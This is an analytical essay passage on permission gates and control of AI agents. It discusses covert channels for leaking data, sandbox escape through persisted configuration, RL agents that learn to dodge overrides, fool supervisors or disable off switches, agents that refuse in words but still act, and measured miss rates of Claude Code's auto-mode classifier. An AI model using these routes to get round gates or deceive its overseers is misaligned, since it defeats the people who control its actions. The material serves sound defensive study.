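Every check had passed because users could name any file and the compiler could write to that directory. The compiler had authority from two sources but couldn't specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy considers having the compiler reject all names in that directory, but some users might have good reason to write there. Rejecting the billing file by name would mean making another change for every other sensitive file. The system's rule for opening files eventually contained fourteen logical operators. New permissions made secure programs insecure, and new restrictions broke legitimate programs.

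The shop's agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It takes requests from customers and acts with the shop's access to every order. If a customer types in a neighbour's order number, the model can look up the order and read out the delivery address without breaking any of the four rules.

Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold its own for the statistics file. The user could then no longer make the compiler write to the billing file just by naming it. In the shop, the scaffold could give each conversation capabilities only for the logged-in customer's orders, and the lookup tool would accept nothing else.

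This requires the shop to rebuild its tools. Hardy, whose company developed an operating system based on capabilities, reports that such systems were usually smaller than conventional ones, but that adding capabilities to existing mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. A language model also chooses which of its capabilities to use, whereas the compiler's code could fix which one it used for each file. An agent that helps an employee with many customers holds capabilities for all of them, so an instruction hidden in one customer's letter could still lead it to use the wrong one. Data-flow rules protect better against this.

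### Tools with a policy of their own

When the model proposes a script, the gate decides once whether it may run. The script can then loop, test conditions and take hundreds of actions, following logic that the model wrote. Rules over tool calls can't be applied to the decisions inside the script.

Anthropic documents this for environment runners, programs that prepare a development environment and then run whatever command follows, so a rule allowing the runner also allows a command that deletes the project. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each command that may follow. For certain other programs that start commands, Claude Code doesn't accept a broad allow rule and asks each time, unless a rule gives the exact command. Narrow permissions require more rules and prompts, and narrow tools can be slow. The robot arm, for example, needed 101 calls to wipe a surface.

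If the shop wants to keep its script runner, it has to confine whatever runs there. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a service program and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. If the service does its job badly, the wrong results are evidence, but a leak usually leaves none. Similarly, somebody will probably notice if one of the shop's sales scripts produces a wrong total, but perhaps not if it copies a list of addresses.

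Lampson distinguishes three kinds of channel through which data can escape:

- storage, such as a file that the confined program writes and another program reads,
- legitimate channels, such as the bill that the service sends its owner, and
- covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer.

A program that calls no other program can't leak through one, but Lampson considers total isolation impractical. His weaker rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call only programs that are trusted or also confined. A sandboxed script that can call an unrestricted tool server breaks this rule. Another rule, masking, lets the caller determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. To apply masking to the shop's emails, fixed code would fill in a template from the order records.

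A cheaper alternative is to limit how much a channel can carry. Suppose the model chooses one of $k$ standard replies for each of $n$ emails, and fixed code determines when and to whom they go. The choices can then carry at most

$$n \log_2 k \text{ bits.}$$

A model that chooses among eight standard replies can encode 3 bits in each email, so 100 emails could carry 300 bits, or about 37 characters of ordinary text. If the model writes in its own words, a single email can contain a complete address. However, eight standard replies won't settle an unusual complaint.

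According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels carries an unreasonable performance penalty. Closing storage channels still takes care, because the designer first has to find all the storage. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

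### Steps that add up

A running total prevents three refunds of 400 on one order, but subagents can jointly exceed the limit if each loop keeps a separate total. Suppose the main agent divides a batch of complaints among five subagents, and each one's gate allows it to open 20 customer files. If the main agent collects the results, it can hold data from 100 files, which no single gate would have allowed.

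The count should therefore be attached to what the rule protects, here the customer files, and every loop should update it before acting. Because the count is shared, one busy subagent can use up the allowance that the others need. The designer also has to choose how often the count resets. A count that never resets will eventually block ordinary work, while one that resets every night allows the same harm to happen more slowly.

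In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how true statements from other agents can also combine to lead an agent to a false belief, although no single message is openly malicious. Checking the user's authority doesn't help, because the messages don't come from the user. They propose a further layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person, and leave its design to future work. Such a layer could expose an approval that a subagent had invented, but it would be less useful against a misleading selection of facts, since each fact might have a good source.

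### Conditions that depend on a model

If the shop pays a refund only when a field in the model's call marks the item as broken, the model decides whether the rule is satisfied, because it fills in that field. The same is true of the product types in AWS's discount policy.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* compared what models said with what they did. Seven models were asked to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six refused in words, but four of those six still made tool calls, although the correct behaviour was to make none. In one run, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient file several times, and then tried to run code that would remove the record. The study is small, with one run per model for this task. It used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, and counted merely reading the file as a failure. Still, relaxing a gate's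 checks after a refusal would have been a mistake with these agents.

The paper proposes comparing each call with the agent's earlier declarations. In recorded runs, such a check flagged every mismatch before the agent changed anything, but this is weak evidence because the check reused the detection logic of the study's own scoring program. The check also detects only contradictions, so an agent that declares nothing, or that first reasons its way to a justification, would pass.

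A second model can judge the call instead, but the two models may share weaknesses. When a proposal must pass two learned gates that each admit 5% of bad proposals, the pair admits 0.25% of them if the gates' errors are independent and 5% if they make the same mistakes. Bensalem and colleagues warn that one misleading prompt can defeat every layer built on the same model. Using different models helps only partly, because they share much of their training data and examine the same plan, and repeated tries raise the risk further.

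The shop can fix this by computing the condition from a record the model can't write, such as the warehouse's inspection of the returned kettle. Often no such record exists, and the shop has to pay for one or ask a person.

### Actions that change later decisions

Suppose the agent can write notes in customer files, and the shop later adds a rule that customers marked "verified" needn't send a photo of the damage. The model may have written "verified" in a customer's file months earlier, after a friendly conversation. The rule would then depend on the model's report, even though it checks the shop's own records.

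A coding agent's settings are stored in files. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session with access to the locations Claude Code loads its configuration from can leave behind hooks, permission rules or tool servers that take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. The agent may therefore avoid the sandbox's restrictions in the second session without having breached them in the first.

Claude Code needs to write to its own configuration directory, so an administrator who isolates the whole program can't make the entire directory read-only. The administrator has to grant access to the directory and then block the sensitive paths inside it. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which wraps the whole program, blocks some dangerous files automatically, but on Linux it lists those files at launch and doesn't cover any that the session creates later. Anthropic therefore advises users to review the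 writable paths after an unattended run. In general, a person has to make or approve every legitimate change to files that the gate will read. This is burdensome with a coding agent, because its tasks often include changing a project's configuration.

Users also loosen the limits on later actions themselves. When a user answers a shell command prompt with "don't ask again", Claude Code normally saves an allow rule for future sessions in that repository. It offers this option only if the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, but the user may still forget months later that the rule exists.

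### Effects outside every gate

The gate limits the agent's effects, whatever the model proposes, only if every effect passes through it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had reached outside organisations' systems.

The remedy is a boundary around the whole agent process, and a virtual machine with its own kernel gives the strongest separation. But Anthropic notes that an agent with outgoing network access can still leak any data it can read, and an agent with write access to a project can still alter its code. The model's provider also receives the prompts and the files that the agent reads, with or without a sandbox. A boundary around the whole process is also harder to administer, because Claude Code can itself enforce only its built-in command sandbox. A company that wants every developer to use a container needs other software to prevent installations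 outside it.

The shop's agent has a simpler way around the gate, because its chat answers aren't tool calls. If the model promises a customer a refund of 740, no money moves and no rule applies, but the shop must then pay or break the promise. The scaffold can hold each answer and check it before the customer sees it. A fixed check can look for amounts above 500, but it would miss a promise to refund "everything you paid", which can commit the shop to the same payment without stating an amount. A learned check might recognise that promise, but the shop would then be relying on another model.

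### Does safety need three layers?

Many of these gaps exist because a gate has to allow or block an action before the relevant fact is available. Bensalem and colleagues use this to argue that no single layer of enforcement can make an agent safe.

In one example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water where needed. Before the robot starts, a check can reject a plan that would take an active camera through a bathroom. The system can detect that room 15 is closed for a medical procedure only after observing the building, and that a resident is stepping into the corridor only during the journey.

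In their notation, an execution is $e = (p, w, x)$, where $p$ is the plan, $w$ the state of the world and $x$ the course of the movement. The information available at the three stages grows:

$$\mathcal{I}_U \subsetneq \mathcal{I}_O \subsetneq \mathcal{I}_F.$$

$\mathcal{I}_U$ contains the request, the policies and the user's role. $\mathcal{I}_O$ adds the observed state of the world, and $\mathcal{I}_F$ adds what happens during execution. The later information is necessary because two runs can have the same plan but differ in whether room 15 is open. A check that uses only $\mathcal{I}_U$ gives both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. The same is true of two runs that differ only in whether somebody enters the corridor.

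They then set three requirements. Before the system observes the world, it must establish that the plan is authorised. Once it has observed the conditions, it must establish that they are suitable, and during the movement it must establish that the movement is safe. They conclude that any design with fewer than three independently certified stages either violates a requirement or performs the three checks one after another inside a single component.

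The second possibility weakens the headline claim. Bensalem and colleagues call enforcement in a single layer "categorically insufficient" in their abstract, but write in an appendix that certification in a single layer isn't logically impossible under every definition. They count a single program that makes all three checks at the right times as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries. So their argument is mainly about timing, and it is sound on that point, because a decision made once, before execution, can't depend on facts that appear later. Visible boundaries also let an auditor test each stage separately.

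None of this rules out fixed control. The paper's middle layer is deterministic, so the same estimate of the world always produces the same verdict, which is meant to make decisions easier to audit. Fixed code can also run at the other two stages, for example as a list of permitted tools before the agent starts and a sandbox while a script runs. A reactive planner reads new information at every step, so it can make the later checks as well. The argument does rule out a gate that approves a whole plan in advance, and one that approves a long-running script without monitoring it as it runs.

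The three stages also fit a shop less well than a robot, because a refund usually leaves no movement to correct and the shop can't decide whether a refund is authorised until it has looked up the order. The stated objection to combining these checks is that an unauthorised plan might already be under way when the combined check finishes. That is a risk for a moving robot, but not for a payment that the gate is still holding. One gate can read the order, check the customer's rights and the current total, and only then release the money.

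More layers don't necessarily mean more safety, either. Each layer in this design protects a different property, and a run is safe only if all three hold:

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \cdot p_{O|U} \cdot p_{F|OU}.$$

Here $p_U$ is the probability that the first property holds, and each later factor is the probability that the next one holds given the earlier ones. With the paper's illustrative values, which aren't measurements, the product is $0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 \approx 0.857$, so about one run in seven would violate at least one property. Because the factors multiply, a weak layer limits the whole system however good the other two are.

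Each layer also checks only the conditions specified for it. If the agent is permitted to issue vouchers, the voucher system is working, and the call runs correctly, all three layers will allow the voucher for 740.

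## Does training under an override teach a model to avoid it?

So far, the model's weights have stayed the same while the gate refused its calls. If the shop also trains the model on its conversations, the model might learn from the refusals to propose smaller refunds, or to offer a voucher for 740 without trying the refund first.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, where a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms do this by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

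### When another action takes effect

The usual mathematical model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the agent's chosen action is the one that takes effect. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dropped this assumption. They define a modified-action Markov decision process as

$$\tilde{\mathcal M} = (\mathcal S, \mathcal A, P_S, P_A, R, \gamma),$$

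where $\mathcal S$ is the set of states, $\mathcal A$ the set of actions, $P_S(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ the reward. The new part is $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ when the agent has policy $\pi$. Without an override, it equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. The function $P_A$ stays fixed while the policy changes. It takes the whole policy as input, so it can also represent a supervisor who tests the agent elsewhere before letting it act.

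Langlois and Everitt describe two incentives that an override can create. An agent has an adversarial state incentive if it can gain by moving to states where the override interferes less. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it can gain by choosing actions that don't trigger the override, or by having a policy that looks acceptable to an inspector. Despite its name, the second incentive includes simple obedience, such as proposing a refund of 480 because the gate refuses 740.

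### Two routes for one complaint

Suppose the shop's agent first chooses between a refund and a voucher. If it chooses a refund, it then proposes either the full 740 or a partial refund of 480. Staff override half of the full refunds at random, instead of holding every large refund, and customers whose refunds are overridden get nothing. Partial refunds and vouchers always go through. The reward is the customer's satisfaction, which is 10 for a full refund, 7 for a partial one, 6 for a voucher and 0 for nothing. With only two steps, $\gamma$ can be 1.

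Q-learning moves its estimate for each action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Q-learning uses the maximum estimated value among the next actions, as if the agent's best next action would take effect. When staff override a full refund, the training log records "nothing" as the action, so Q-learning updates its estimate for "nothing" and leaves its estimate for the full refund at 10. The agent therefore values the refund route at 10 and keeps proposing full refunds.

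Sarsa, another common algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of a single next action. In what Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, that action is sampled from the agent's own policy, and the result is the same as for Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa instead uses the action that took effect. Half of these actions are worth 10 and half are worth 0, so the agent values the refund route at 5 and switches to vouchers. If it did reach the second step, it would still propose the full refund, because it values that action itself at 10.

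An evolution strategy tries whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward. Full refunds bring an average reward of 5, vouchers 6 and partial refunds 7.

| Learner | First choice | Second choice | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Refund | Full | 5 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Voucher | None | 6 |
| Evolution strategy | Refund | Partial | 7 |

If staff override full refunds with probability $p$, Empirical Sarsa stops taking the refund route when $10(1-p) < 6$, or $p > 0.4$. The evolution strategy switches to partial refunds when $p > 0.3$. It obeys the staff only because doing so earns the most reward here. If a voucher were worth 8, the evolution strategy would choose vouchers too.

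The training log matters as much as the algorithm. If the log recorded the action the agent proposed instead of the one that took effect, the agent would learn about the override as it does any other feature of its environment. Q-learning's estimate for a full refund would fall to 5, and the agent would choose partial refunds.

### What the algorithms did in experiments

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be optimal without any override, if training covers every action in every state infinitely often and meets some technical conditions. Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but they don't always have one.

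In their main experiment, an agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, with a 10% chance of ending up in the other one. In simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from these numbers.

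| Algorithm | Preferred setting | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and completed the task properly would average a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more than that by behaving well only where the supervisor was testing it. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest rewards may be preferable, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed. A shop that relies on tests in a simulated store before release is vulnerable to this deception, while a gate that reads only the proposed call is not.

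Two further experiments show that ignoring modifications to an agent's actions can also be harmful. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it has disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the off switch but avoided the whisky. An agent that ignores every modification also fails to account for damage to itself. The designer can get the desired behavior in both cases by recording the executed action when a supervisor intervenes and the agent's chosen action when its equipment is faulty.

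Langlois and Everitt showed that an algorithm can learn on-policy, meaning from the policy it is currently following, and still ignore the override, as Virtual Sarsa does. Earlier researchers had wrongly attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns on-policy.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, had already asked how a person could interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. These shutdowns make the outdoor work less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay indoors.

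They treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. Let $I(h)$ say how strongly the history $h$ calls for an interruption, from 0 to 1, and let $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ be the policy that the interruption imposes. The agent then follows

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h),$$

where $\theta_t$ limits how often interruptions take effect. An algorithm is safely interruptible if, for every $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is some sequence $\theta_t$ that approaches 1 and for which

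$$V^*_t - V^\pi_t \to 0.$$

Here $V^*_t$ is the value of acting optimally from time $t$ on, and $V^\pi_t$ is the value of the agent's learned policy, both assuming no further interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the goal as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

Q-learning doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, because the maximum in its update doesn't depend on which next action the interruption imposes. Sarsa can learn to avoid them. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, the best behaviour is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 once interruptions take effect at least half the time. Sarsa then settles on another behaviour, which never reaches the state where interruptions happen and is worth 1.8, or 0.2 less than the best behaviour would be worth if the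 interruptions stopped. Safe Sarsa fixes this by sampling the next action in its update from the agent's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does.

These results don't carry over directly to a gate that refuses every forbidden call. The proofs assume that interruptions sometimes fail, so that the agent keeps learning what happens without them. The shop's gate never lets an unapproved refund of 740 through, so Q-learning would never observe its reward. If the agent learned only from executed actions, its estimate for that refund would stay at an arbitrary initial value, which would partly determine its behaviour. The shop could let some unapproved refunds through in a simulation, but not with real money.

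### Shielding

A shield is a gate that is present during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment can make any move the model allows, and find the states from which the agent can always avoid breaking the rule. The shield permits an action only if the action is certain to lead to another of these states.

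For example, a water tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second when open, and must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The tank might not drain at all in that time, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The shield allows every action that is safe according to its model of the tank, but the guarantee fails if that model is wrong.

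A shield can act before or after the agent's choice. Before the choice, it gives the agent a list of safe actions. After the choice, it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, and the trainer has to decide what the agent should learn from the correction. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options:

- With a penalty, the agent learns that the unsafe action is bad without ever carrying it out. Its final policy may still contain unsafe actions.
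- Without a penalty, the unsafe action gets the reward of the safe one that replaced it. The agent has no reason to stop proposing it.

The shield has to remain in place after training in both cases. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the only agent to find the best path ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty. But *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reports that a penalty improved training in tests of balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor.

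A penalty can also lead an agent to avoid supervision. Suppose the shop doesn't offer partial refunds and staff override 30% of full refunds. Attempting a full refund then earns $0.7 \times 10 = 7$ on average, more than the 6 for a voucher. If the shop adds a penalty of 4 for each override, the average falls to $7 - 0.3 \times 4 = 5.8$. An agent that maximises reward now prefers vouchers, which nobody checks. If partial refunds were available, the agent would choose them instead, and the same penalty would do no harm.

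Removing the shield after training exposes whatever the agent failed to learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns against switching a shield off suddenly, because the agent will have come to rely on it too much. The paper proposes applying the shield less and less often, so that the agent experiences the consequences of unsafe actions. This makes sense only where those consequences are tolerable.

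Adding a shield only after training has a different drawback. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with the shield outperformed agents given it only afterward. An agent trained without it may have learned an unsafe strategy that conflicts with the shield, so each correction disrupts its plan.

| During training | In use | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on | Gate on | The agent adapts to the gate, including any gaps |
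| Gate off | Gate on | No chance to learn the gaps in training, but more refusals and disrupted plans |
| Gate on | Gate off | Unsafe proposals take effect |

### What this implies for language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small simulated worlds, and the convergence proofs assume a finite table with a separate estimate for each state and action. A language model has no such table, so training on one refusal can change its behaviour in thousands of other situations. By the time the shop trains it, it has also been trained on text about rules, supervisors and refusals.

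Developers also tend to train language models with policy-gradient methods, which make outputs more likely when they lead to high rewards. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, on a problem with three actions that gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the override favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to exploit this and earned an average reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa averaged −0.46, and REINFORCE averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

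There is still reason to expect a model to adapt to the override. A language model usually learns from the text it wrote, so the log contains its proposed call followed by the gate's refusal. If the gate's decision depends only on the call and the recorded state, the override is an ordinary part of the environment, and a policy-gradient method should move the model towards whatever earns more reward under the gate. Training may stop at a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. This is an inference from theory. A limited search found no experiment that trained a language model agent with a fixed gate in place and measured whether it learned to avoid the gate.

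Related work trains models to refuse. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains three open models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, using rewards for safety and a refusal call that ends the run. The model chooses to make this call, so no override replaces its choice. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents to handle malicious requests and tool outputs. Both methods train the priority into the model, and neither tests how a model responds to a gate it can't switch off.

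Other researchers add gates to models without retraining them. *MENTOR* (2026) brings both kinds of shield to language models. Its token shield acts before the choice, by changing the probabilities of tool names and arguments while the model writes a call. Its prompt shield blocks a finished call and explains why, but small open models may struggle to follow the advice. Sankar and colleagues found that feedback from their gate reduced repeated blocked calls, and that four of five models completed more tasks with it than with a bare denial. The models adapted within a run as the gate's designers wanted, but this doesn't show what they would learn from thousands of rewarded runs.

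To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the gate and one without. They could then put both behind the same gate and count refused calls, completed tasks and uses of a known gap in it. They would also have to vary the reward for using the gap, because training is unlikely to teach a model to use it if obeying the gate brings a higher reward.

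### Complete and incomplete gates

Training can change what a model proposes without changing what a complete gate admits. Wan and colleagues' bound covers any model, including one that has adapted to the gate over months, provided that no effect bypasses the gate and its records stay accurate. Training also can't reward the model for a forbidden effect that never happens. In the example, if the shop counts vouchers towards the same limit as refunds, a voucher for 740 needs approval too, and the partial refund is the best remaining choice. The incentive to avoid refusals then leads the model to comply.

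If the gate leaves some actions unchecked, the same incentive can lead the model to use them more as training continues. Suppose a model responds to a refusal in 1% of cases by issuing a voucher, which the gate doesn't check, and each round of training multiplies the odds of this response by 1.5 because customers like it. The share rises to 37% after 10 rounds and 97% after 20. The growth rate is invented, but a response that was rare before training could become the model's normal behaviour without any change to the gate.

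Learned gates have this problem even if every call passes through them, because they mistakenly allow some calls they should block. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions. A gate's error rate before the agent is trained, such as 5%, is therefore a poor guide to its error rate afterwards.

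This can happen even if the shop doesn't use reinforcement learning. If it fine-tunes the model on the conversations that customers rated highest, it will select those in which a refused refund ended with a generous voucher. The shop should look for such conversations before training on them, close the gaps they reveal, and measure the gate's failures again after every round of training.

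## Who decides the cases that fixed rules leave open?

Suppose an employee tells the shop's agent to "clear out the old complaints", and the model proposes to delete 60 complaint files. None of the shop's prohibitions covers files, so rule 4 lets the call run. Whether it should run depends on what the employee meant, since she may have wanted to archive the files or delete only the oldest ones.

A ranked list produces a decision for every call, because its last rule or its default covers whatever the other rules don't. But the default treats all of these calls alike. Some are new, like the first voucher, and the shop can write a rule for vouchers once somebody has thought of them. The deletion is harder because it depends on what the employee said, and fixed code can't interpret her words reliably. A rule that looks for "delete" in her messages would also allow the deletion if she wrote "don't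 delete anything yet".

The two customers with the kettles had identical records, so nobody could tell them apart. Here, a colleague who read the employee's message could often work out what she wanted, or at least notice that it was unclear. The gate can refuse such calls or refer them to a person or a learned gate. Refusing is the safest choice, but it can stop much ordinary work, as FORGE's strict information-flow rules did.

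### Asking a person

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. Anthropic attributes these rates to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The percentages alone don't prove this, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless.

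Fatigue can also change the rules themselves, because users who are asked for approval too often may replace a rule that requires it with one that allows everything. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used `bypassPermissions` or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users had allowed every command beginning with `python`.

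Anthropic tested people's attention directly in a study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research firm. They did coding work in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

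The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode, the learned gate in Claude Code, blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

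Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits the fatigue explanation, but the testers missed most of the commands even early on.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the conditions probably helped the classifier. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while the case of the employee's 60 files is hard because the danger isn't clear. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each refused in these sessions, which matters because a gate that refused everything would have blocked all 1,053 dangerous ones.

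Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap, and a model graded the harm.

### How auto mode judges a call

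Auto mode runs tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, without review. It also skips review for edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. Most other calls that the permission rules haven't settled go to the classifier, a language model with a written policy.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so the agent can't argue for its proposal, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. Under the policy, a request authorises only what it states, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a bulk deletion. By the same standard, the classifier should block the deletion of the 60 complaint files.

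If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it, because the tool results have been removed.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on calls from its own employees, on overeager actions (in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised) and on artificial attempts to leak data.

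| | False alarms in 10,000 real calls | Missed, of 52 real overeager actions | Missed, of 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure is about nine of the 52 actions, and with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample excludes any that nobody noticed.

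In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, one user said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission for a forced push, which can overwrite earlier work. Anthropic tried to fix such errors by rewording the policy, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

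When overeager calls are rare, most refusals can be mistakes even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one call in 1,000 is overeager. Out of 10,000 calls, the classifier would correctly block about eight of the ten overeager ones and wrongly block about 40 others, so five out of six refusals would be mistakes. Each mistake does little harm, because the model is given the reason and can try another approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code escalates to a person, which limits the risk from repeated tries. If no person is available, the run ends.

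### A stress test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on tasks where an agent could easily go too far. They wrote 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they covered and how much damage a mistake could do.

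For example, a user asked the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", while jobs for other tickets and other users had similar names. A fixed policy determined the permitted targets from the ticket number, the owner and the environment. Ji and colleagues then had a language model check whether each state-changing action complied with this policy. A person who checked 50 of the model's verdicts agreed with 44.

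| Actions | Total | Unsafe | Unsafe and allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 160 | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits exempt from review | 93 | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The exempt edits account for 51 of the 115 misses, or 44%. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, which had the same effect in the test environment. The agent was using another available tool rather than trying to evade the gate, much as the shop's model might offer a voucher after a refused refund. In a real cloud account, editing a local list might delete nothing, so how much this gap matters depends on where a project keeps its records.

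Closing the gap wouldn't have been enough, because the classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review. It also blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request covered a broad group, although the mix of tasks explains part of this difference. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to bulk operations more than it checks whether the user authorised a particular target.

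Vague wording doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit requests and 87.8% for the vaguest, with no steady trend between them. However, the test used one agent model, one run per request and four kinds of artificial task. The results also apply to auto mode as of April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository contains unsaved work that a command would discard.

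### Why 17% and 81% measure different things

A miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a gate allows, so it depends on which dangerous actions the testers collect. Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions came from ordinary work. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and telling them apart could require tool results that the classifier doesn't receive. They caution that their miss rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's rate and don't contradict it.

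The chance that an agent will do harm in a day's work also depends on how often it proposes something dangerous, so neither figure measures that chance alone. In the stress test, 142 of the 253 actions were unsafe, which would be an unusually high share in normal use. The shop should therefore test a learned gate on its own difficult cases, such as employees' vague requests about customer files, and separately measure how often such cases occur.

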